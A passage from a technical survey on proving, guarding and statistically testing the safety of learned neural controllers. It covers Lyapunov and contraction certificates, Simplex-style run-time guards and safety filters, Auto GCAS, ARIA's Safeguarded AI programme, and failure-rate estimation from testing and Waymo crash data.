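V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network built so that it can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. Two different states then never give the same output, so V is zero only at the target.

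They tested six kinds of Lyapunov function on two plants with two states each, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. The controllers had 177 parameters. On the pendulum, the new design certified a region with an average area of 132, more than twice the 60 for the classical quadratic function xᵀPx. Extending the regions outwards without retraining raised these areas to 821 for the new design and 324 for the quadratic function. On the vehicle, the new design was only slightly ahead before the extension, with 13.6 against 12.1. After it, the quadratic function was far ahead, with 56 against 24, so it remains a serious competitor on small plants.

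The pendulum is also an easy test, since its motor can produce about eight times the maximum torque from gravity. The proofs exclude a small zone around the target, where the decrease in V is too small for the solver to confirm, so they show that the plant gets close to the target but not that it converges to it.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, worked with a larger plant, a quadrotor drone with ten states. They certified *contraction*, which means that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other:

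distance(t) ≤ e^(−ct) · distance(0)

In the running example with a = 1.5 and u = −2x, two trajectories that stay within 0.5 approach each other at a rate of c = 0.5 per second under any shared disturbance. Contraction suits a drone that has to follow a planned path, because the plan is itself a trajectory and the drone's actual path converges to it.

For most plants, ordinary distance doesn't shrink all the time, so a second network learns a *metric*, a matrix M(x) that measures distance differently in different states. The condition to prove is

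MJ + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2cM ⪯ 0

where J contains the partial derivatives of the closed loop, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound every entry of a matrix over a whole region of states, and then test the worst matrix within those bounds. A ten-by-ten matrix has 100 entries, so trying every combination of upper and lower limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics card can do in parallel.

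They also reduced swelling by rearranging the formula. In a one-dimensional example, the program bounded two algebraically equal expressions term by term and got different ranges. The standard form gave −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction, while the rearranged form gave −5 to 0, which does.

Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, with roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. This is a considerable advance on plants with two states, but the guarantee holds only while the drone stays in the region, and the proof does not ensure that it will. In simulation, some trajectories left the region and came back. The proof also sets no limit on the commands, although real motors have one. At the certified rate of 0.1 per second, the learned distance halves about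 every seven seconds, but the bounds on the metric allow the ordinary distance to grow up to sevenfold first.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but this may introduce new faults elsewhere. Blocking the command that led directly to the unsafe state often doesn't help either, because the controller may have made the mistake several steps earlier. For example, a car may already be going too fast to brake in time.

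In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, a procedure that looks for that earlier mistake in controllers that divide the state space into cells and issue one fixed command in each. ReachECO runs a reachability analysis, which also covers the motion between control steps, until some box of states leads to an unsafe state. It then looks for other commands from that box that would keep the plant safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches again from there, looking one step further ahead.

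Repairs for different failures can conflict, because they may need different commands in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs, and stays close to the original controller where possible. The result is a small lookup table that corrects the controller's output in the repaired cells and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If the procedure can't find a repair, it reports "unknown".

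In a test with a car approaching a slower one, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for unlimited time. It changed about 8% of the controller's cells when given the states from which braking could no longer prevent a crash, and about 13% when given only the fact that a collision was unsafe. Retraining the same kind of controller on the verifier's counterexamples also produced a certificate but changed 97% of the cells. After ReachECO's repairs, the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

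In another test, a simulated car had completed 1,000 random runs without a failure, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three time steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the system. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the changes removed a real danger, since the violation may have existed only in the verifier's enlarged sets. The 1,000 runs don't rule out a real danger, because random tests easily miss rare failures. An operator who needs a proof would make the 39 changes either way.

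### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million into a programme built on this view. Dalrymple, as programme director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). General-purpose AI models would help experts write an auditable mathematical model of an application and its safety specification. The AI models would also search for a proof that a neural controller meets the specification, and adapt the controller to make it easier to verify. A formally verified proof checker would have to accept the proof before the controller could run. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

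ARIA's plan focused on cyber-physical control, with possible applications in balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and allocating mobile-phone channels. One strand aimed to show, at least in simulation, that a learned controller for a complex and important system could have proven safety bounds and outperform controllers without them. ARIA set aside £18 million for this strand, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Other money went to theory, including a team under Alessandro Abate working on certifying AI agents. Abate also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the work on ReachECO.

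In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. General-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway, so there was much less value in paying a team to develop those skills. ARIA decided to spend more on the mathematical tools instead, and to extend them from cyber-physical control to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple now favoured a formally verified firewall as the demonstration.

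ARIA also dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects were to run to completion. The programme had been meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than open access to a general chatbot, and it had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA's stated reason for dropping the call, which had little to do with control, was that this assumption was false.

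A new programme thesis followed in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she confirms that the £18 million went to tools and adds that a timely international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where verified software has already withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. It plans to move on to cyber-physical control as the tools mature.

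These reasons do not include any failure of proofs about control loops. But because of the change, the view lacks the demonstration that would have supported it best, a certified learned controller for something as large as a power grid. Ammann accepts that a conventional proof for such a controller may be infeasible and hopes to use learned certificates instead. Researchers have so far found certificates of this kind for pendulums and small drones. The programme ends in late 2027.

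## The case for guarding an unproved controller at run time

It may be years before anyone can prove the safety of a learned controller large enough for a power grid. Supporters of run-time guards think engineers can use such a controller without proving anything about it. Engineers would instead prove two small components, a *backup controller* that may perform poorly but keeps the plant safe, and a *run-time guard* that checks the learned controller in operation and hands control to the backup in time. If the proof covers every command the actuators can deliver, the plant stays safe whatever command the learned controller outputs.

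Only the guard needs a proof, so the proof stays the same size however large the network grows. Engineers can retrain the network every night without redoing the proof, and the same guard works for a human pilot or for code that a supplier keeps secret. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as coming to dominate safety enforcement in real autonomous systems, and says that proving a complex neural controller safe is often impossible.

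### From Simplex to black boxes

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who called it *Simplex*. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addressed industrial computers, whose owners wanted to change the software without endangering the plant. According to Crenshaw (2008), a 2001 article by Sha combined a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one to get the features of the first and the safety of the second.

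Sorting a list illustrates the principle. A fast program that nobody has proved correct sorts the list, and a short checker checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but proven program sorts the original list. A plant is harder to protect because a bad command has already changed its state by the time a checker can examine the outcome. The guard therefore has to act while the backup controller can still recover the plant. For linear plants, Simplex used a Lyapunov function to define an ellipse of recoverable states, and the guard switched to the backup before the state left the ellipse.

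In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrain the network on the commands that caused the switch. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) replaces the fixed region with reachable sets that the guard computes as the vehicle drives.

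In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also remove the need to prove that the backup controller is safe. In this design, the backup only proposes a recovery path, and a checker simulates it. If the path is safe, the system stores it and carries on. If not, the system follows the last stored path, which was safe when the checker approved it. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks. In simulated groups of F-16s, the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

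*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for controllers built on large general-purpose models. The backup controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not match the model's capabilities.

### How early the guard has to switch

In the running example, a is at most 1.5, disturbances are at most 0.1, and commands are limited to 1. The Lyapunov proof in the previous section showed that the backup, u = −2x, is safe for any deviation below 0.6. The guard reads the state every 0.1 seconds.

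Between two readings the network controls the plant unchecked, and the worst it can do is push outwards at full strength. The deviation then follows dx/dt = 1.5x + 1.1, so after a time h it has grown from x₀ to

x(h) = (x₀ + 0.733)·exp(1.5h) − 0.733

Setting this equal to 0.6 with h = 0.1 gives x₀ = 0.414. The worst command takes the plant from 0.41 to 0.595, where the backup can still recover it, but from 0.42 to 0.607, where even a full command may be too weak. The guard must therefore switch to the backup as soon as the magnitude of a reading exceeds 0.414.

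The backup's commands now also last 0.1 seconds each. The Lyapunov proof did not cover this case, but the same formula does. When the deviation x is between 0.414 and 0.5, the next deviation is at most 0.946x + 0.011, which is smaller than x. When x is between 0.5 and 0.6, the full command keeps the next deviation below 0.6.

Slower checks leave the network less room:

| Time between checks | Largest deviation at which the network keeps control |
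|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.580 |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.503 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.414 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.254 |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.116 |
| 0.4 seconds | none |

At 0.4 seconds, the worst command could carry even a plant that starts exactly on target past 0.6.

A guard can do better if it reads each command before the actuator does. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that predicts the next state under the proposed command and accepts the command if that state is recoverable. With a check every 0.1 seconds, a command u is acceptable at a positive deviation x if

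1.162x + 0.108(u + 0.1) ≤ 0.6

At a deviation of 0.5, the network may then issue any command up to about 0.07. A network that counters the deviation strongly enough can keep control up to a deviation of 0.6, and any other network loses control only when its command is dangerous.

### Shields

If the controller chooses from a short list of commands, engineers can work out in advance which ones are safe in each state. They divide the states into cells, and for each cell a program rules out every command that could take the plant to an unsafe state. A cell with no commands left also counts as unsafe, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. The resulting table is a *shield*, which blocks the ruled-out commands at run time.

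Suppose the network in the running example can choose only −1, 0 or 1, and each cell is 0.1 wide. The shield allows all three commands at positive deviations up to 0.4. From 0.4 to 0.5 it blocks the command 1, and from 0.5 to 0.6 it allows only −1. The same rules apply to negative deviations, with the signs reversed.

Because of the curse of dimensionality, the table for a small drone would need 10²⁴ cells. Potok (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided gridding the drone's motion by computing a reachable set for each proposed action. The simulated drone had nine state variables and had to put out a spreading fire without hitting obstacles. A drone moves the same way wherever it is, so the program could reuse a set from one place in another, and an ordinary laptop could run it. The learner also received a large penalty for each blocked action, which taught it to stop proposing such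 actions. The learned policies never entered an unsafe state in the scenarios Potok tested.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A switch either accepts the network's command or throws it away. A *safety filter* looks for the nearest safe command instead. For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d and a network command v, it solves

minimise ‖u − v‖² over the commands u that the actuators can deliver
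subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + d) + γh(x) ≥ 0 for every allowed d

The function h is a *control barrier function*, positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the plant nears the edge. The function resembles a barrier certificate with the sign reversed, but the engineer only has to show that at every state in the set, some available command meets the condition. The objective is quadratic in u and the constraints are linear, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can usually solve within one control step. The condition has to hold for infinitely many disturbances, but if they fill a box, checking its corners is enough.

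In the running example, take h = 0.6 − x for positive deviations and γ = 5. With the worst a and d, the constraint becomes

u ≤ 5(0.6 − x) − 1.5x − 0.1 = 2.9 − 6.5x

At a deviation of 0.3, the largest permitted command is 0.95, so the filter allows almost any command from the network. At 0.5, the largest is −0.35, so the filter passes a command of −0.5 unchanged but replaces a command of 1 with −0.35. At 0.6, the filter permits only −1, the strongest correction the actuator can make.

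The mathematics assumes that the filter updates its command continuously. If an engineer sets γ to 20 to give the network more freedom, the constraint permits commands up to 1.15 at a deviation of 0.5, so a command of 1 passes. If the filter updates only every 0.1 seconds, that command can take the deviation to 0.70 before the next update. With that interval, γ has to stay below about 9.3.

Finding h is the hardest part for larger plants. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that avoids this difficulty by simulating the backup controller from the current state and building its constraints from the simulated path. This takes more computation during operation, and model errors matter more as the path gets longer.

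The Robotarium is a remotely accessible robot laboratory where users submit their own code to steer a swarm of small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Checking every program in advance would be impractical, so a simple filter alters commands that would cause a collision. The planning model for these robots is simple enough that engineers could work out the safe set exactly.

### Sandboxed learning and Safe-visor

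Guards can also be useful before deployment, because a network issues its worst commands early in training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Platzer presents work with Nathan Fulton on learning within limits that have been proved safe. In their example, a car approaches a stopped car. A theorem prover first shows that the moving car is safe if it may brake at any time but accelerate only when it could still stop in time. This rule permits many ways of driving, including never moving. The learner looks for a useful one by trial and error, while a monitor derived from the proof checks each choice.

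Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 5. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car may accelerate only when the stopped car is at least 42.8 metres away. If it checks once a second, the distance rises to 69.4 metres.

Fulton and Platzer's main theorem shows that the safety proof for the rule also applies to any policy the learner finds, provided the equations of motion are accurate. When a second monitor detects that the equations are inaccurate, the learner may try commands outside the rule, and it is rewarded for returning to conditions that the model describes. The theorem doesn't guarantee the car's safety during those attempts.

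These guards all need a bound on the disturbance. Without one, a guard can guarantee safety only with some probability. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives such a guarantee. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) explains that the name "Safe-visor" combines *safety advisor* and *supervisor*. The advisor computes the command that gives the plant its best chance of staying safe, and the supervisor decides whether to use that command or the network's.

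The supervisor takes past commands into account. If the specification tolerates a 1% chance of failure, for example, it could accept a risky command early in a mission and refuse the same command later, once earlier risks have used up most of that 1%. Both parts work from a finite approximation of the plant, so the guarantee must allow for the approximation error. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the method to plants with an uncooperative second player and applies it to a physical test-bed.

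### Ground-collision avoidance

The best-known run-time guard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes within a set margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

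In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over as the instructor shouted "two recover" for the third time, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch announced that Israel's F-16s would get Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. She said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same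 count but refers to 2020 as a future date, so the true number is probably higher by now. The US Navy is also about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

This is strong evidence that a simple guard can save lives without a model of the controller it overrides. But the controller here is a trained pilot, who rarely makes a fatal mistake. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. If a learned controller made a fatal error once every 1,000 hours and a guard caught 98% of them, the aircraft would still crash once every 50,000 hours, which is 20,000 times the rate aviation's limit allows.

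### Learned agents on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, since at least December 2022, when AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests reported by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Later agents flew it in dogfights. An agent for evading missiles followed, trained on billions of simulated missions. It completed more than a hundred test points in flight, according to Army Recognition. Lockheed Martin's engineers tested changes to that agent within hours and loaded them onto the aircraft in the field, according to The Aviationist (2026). Updating a controller that quickly would be hard if each version needed its own proof.

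In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, and it made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, 2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested improved safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. In July, the Air Force flew the first standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

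A pilot who can take over with a switch is also a backup controller, but an unproved one. These flights therefore show that learned agents can fly a fighter under supervision, but they are much weaker evidence that a proved guard could replace the supervisor.

### What the guard has to know

Critics point out that the guard needs a model of the plant, just as a proof of the network would. In the running example, the threshold of 0.414 relies on a being at most 1.5. If a is actually 2, no controller can guarantee recovery from a deviation above 0.45, and one bad command from 0.414 could take the plant to 0.63. Guards for traffic also need a model of other people. The guard in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* assumes that the opposing vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. This assumption fails if the other driver brakes hard.

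Supporters can reply that a guard can work with a crude model, because wide bounds on the model's error take away only some of the network's freedom. This is a good answer as long as somebody knows the bounds.

The guard also needs an accurate measurement of the state. A sensor error of up to 0.05 lowers the threshold in the example from 0.414 to 0.364. A broken sensor is worse because a guard acting on false data can cause the accident it was built to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Something similar happened on the Qantas A330 in 2008.

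Auto GCAS monitors its own inputs and turns itself off when one fails, which works because a pilot is still flying the aircraft. If the guard of an unproved learned controller turned itself off, the controller would be left to run the system alone, so its guard needs redundant sensors and has to keep working after a failure.

### Plants without a safe backup

A delivery robot can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. Engineers like such backups because they require no further decisions. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a walking robot can't safely freeze in mid-stride. In the running example, disturbances of size 1 would leave no deviation from which recovery is certain, so a guard would have nothing to switch to. The black-box version of Simplex doesn't solve this, because each stored path still has to end somewhere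 safe.

Even a good backup can't be used in every situation. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to pull up. Several guards on one vehicle can also require conflicting manoeuvres. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, avoiding the ground may take it into that airspace. Some designs handle the most urgent danger first and allow the other violation. Others plan for both together, which can find a better manoeuvre but costs far more to develop.

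Wang and colleagues enlarge the safe region by letting the guard choose among several controllers. They compute an invariant set for each one, and the guard permits only controllers whose set contains the current state. The vehicle can then operate anywhere in the union of these sets, and switching controllers cannot take it outside. But every controller now needs its own proof, even if it is a neural network, and avoiding such proofs was much of the reason to use a guard.

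### What overrides cost

A guard restricts the network most near the edge of the safe region, where a skilled controller may gain the most. With checks every 0.1 seconds, the simple switch in the running example prevents the network from acting in the outer 31% of the recoverable range, even if the network would have handled every state there correctly.

Unnecessary overrides also make people turn guards off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground, because an alert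 pilot will already have acted by then.

Switching can do harm even when every switch is correct. Suppose the network in the example always commands 1, the guard switches at 0.414, a is 1 and there is no disturbance. The network pushes the plant outward, the backup brings it back within three or four steps, and the cycle repeats. About twice a second, the command jumps from roughly −0.8 to 1 and then to −1. The plant stays safe, but the repeated reversals would wear out a valve or make passengers ill.

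A guard can avoid this *chatter* by keeping the backup in control until the danger has clearly passed, but this makes the interruptions longer. A filter avoids it more smoothly. With γ = 5 and the same network, the deviation settles at 0.527 under a steady command of −0.527. The plant is then safe but stays far from its target indefinitely, because the guard enforces only safety and progress toward the target depends on the network.

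A guard also adds hardware and software that can fail, and may give attackers another way in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller can do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also do not regard a guard as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

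## The case for statistical evidence from tests and operation

Proofs and guards both start from equations for the plant, and the bounds in those equations can be wrong. Engineers who put statistics first argue that no model of a plant is perfect, so a failure rate measured on the real system is worth more than a theorem about equations. Real operation includes the true actuator lag, the true sensor errors and any influence that nobody thought to list. The proof that k = 3 stabilises the running example doesn't cover a flipped sign bit in the computer's memory, but a long enough test would include such flips at their natural rate.

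Engineers can count failures without understanding the controller, so the method works equally well for a neural network. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. According to Smart Cities Dive, the head of the US association of state highway safety offices wants driverless cars "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video.

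### The rule of three

Suppose the closed loop fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of n hours without a failure is then exp(−λn). If λ were 3/n, this chance would be exp(−3), or about 5%. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3/n

If the running example stays within its limits throughout a 1,000-hour test, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most three per 1,000 hours, without knowing a, k or the lag. A single failure during the test would raise that bound to about 4.7.

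"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of going this well. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

To show that a failure rate is below aviation's limit of one per billion hours, a test has to run for three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years. The fleet of 12,000 airliners from the first section, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 83 years.

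The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

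That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about five billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

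### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the same distance as in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance. The table gives the crash counts implied by the reductions Waymo has published. The intervals come from the standard Poisson calculation for those counts and treat the human rate as exact.

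| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and data on human crashes from police records. It counts only human crashes on ordinary streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. This difference is larger than the sampling error, and the confidence intervals don't account for it.

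IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison from a research institute funded by American insurers, supports the same conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

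Neither comparison covers motorways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But that can't explain much of the difference, because the airbag figures show a similar reduction and don't depend on whether anyone is inside.

Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers at the national rate would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could only just claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has too few miles to detect a difference. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because none disclosed its driverless mileage.

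### Why the same argument fails for aircraft

The airliner fleet above flies 36 million hours a year, more than four times as many as Waymo's cars drive. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drove over four million miles a week in early 2026, which is about eight million hours a year at 25 miles per hour. But aviation's limit for a single failure condition is 270 times lower than the death rate for human driving, which is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the same speed.

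Cars also have many mild failures to learn from. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so a self-driving fleet needs less than a million injury-free miles to show that it injures people less often. By contrast, an uncommanded dive in an airliner could kill hundreds of people the first time it happens.

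A new flight controller has no fleet in service. If it completes a 3,000-hour test programme without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, which is a million times too weak. Enough evidence would accumulate only after the aircraft had begun carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* raises the same problem for cars. Waymo uses its crash record as a check after the fact and approves each new software release by other methods.

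### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, had already made the general case against measuring such low rates. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before its first failure. With one copy on test, that would take more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

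They then examined the known shortcuts. One, the *reliability growth model*, fits a curve to the failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, and extrapolates it. In one experimental program, fixing bugs reduced the failure rate from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 by the sixth bug. On the fitted curve, each further fix cuts the rate about fourfold, and the program meets the target after 23. But the last of those bugs causes failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

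Voting between separately written programs reduces the testing needed only if the programs can be assumed to fail independently. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, this gives about one system failure in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough without assuming independence would take as long as testing the whole system.

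Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that take inputs infrequently. Software that takes one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could reach the target in 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, so with the same processing time its tests could run no faster than real time.

Computing power has since weakened this part of the argument. A million simulated flights running in parallel would accumulate 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. But the engineers would be testing a simulator, so they would lose the main advantage of statistical evidence, which is that it comes from the real plant.

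The argument is also a problem for advocates of proof. Butler and Finelli point out that when failures are this rare, no experiment can show whether formal verification produces more reliable software than voting. Anyone who prefers one method has to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

### Adding what engineers already know

Ashmore (*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, 2014) replies that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Lorenzo Strigini, who worked with Zhao, accepts the RAND result but limits it to someone whose only evidence is accident-free driving in a system that doesn't change, in a message quoted by Jones (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025).

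Engineers usually have other evidence, which they can add using *conservative Bayesian inference*. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities after the test. Few assessors can justify so much detail, so Zhao and colleagues ask only for a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most ε". They then consider every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

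After n hours without a failure, the odds that the rate is below a required limit p are at least

θ/(1 − θ) · exp((p − ε)n)

where θ is the assessor's confidence before the test. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. Reaching 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver then takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about as many miles as the rule of three requires, and one who starts at 10% needs more.

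This makes car testing far more practical, but testing to the aviation target remains impractical. With the same 90% starting confidence, verifying a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour still takes about 750 million hours. Zhao and colleagues concede that some targets will remain too high to verify.

The starting confidence also needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. In the example, the verified subsystem would reduce the driving required by about 200 million miles, so this form of statistical evidence depends on the proofs and guards it was meant to replace.

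### Getting more out of each test

*Directed search* uses the results of earlier tests to look for failures, as in the search that found the edge of the tanh network's safe region in twelve runs. Each failure it finds is a real failure of the system under test, however the tests were chosen. But the search doesn't measure how often failures occur in service, and if it finds none, it gives no bound on their rate.

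*Importance sampling* turns a search for failures into a rate. Only about one random run of the tanh network in 14,500 fails, so estimating its failure rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 1.4 million ordinary runs. Suppose the engineer instead draws starting deviations from a bell curve four times as wide, with a standard deviation of 6. About a third of the runs now fail. To correct for this, each failure counts only as

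w(x) = f(x)/g(x)

where f is the probability density of x in service and g its density in the test. A failure at a deviation of 6, just outside the safe region, counts as about 0.002 of a failure. The average of these weights over all runs estimates the true failure rate, and about 1,700 runs give the same 10% error.

The estimate is correct on average if the engineer knows f and g covers every region where failures occur. Either condition can fail without warning. For example, if the engineer drew deviations from a narrow curve around +6, the tests would almost never include −6. The estimate would then be half the true rate, yet its calculated error would be small.

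In the *scenario approach* to choosing a design, the engineer draws N scenarios at random and picks the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. The formula from the section on guarantees, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), gives about 4,800 scenarios when the design has d = 10 adjustable numbers, ε is 1% and β is one in a million. The chosen design then fails in at most 1% of new scenarios, except for a one-in-a-million chance that the sample was unlucky. The method works because at most d of the scenarios determine the best design. Removing any of the others would leave the design unchanged, so they act as independent tests. The scenarios must be independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in service, and the optimisation problem must be convex, which roughly means that any local optimum is also the best overall.

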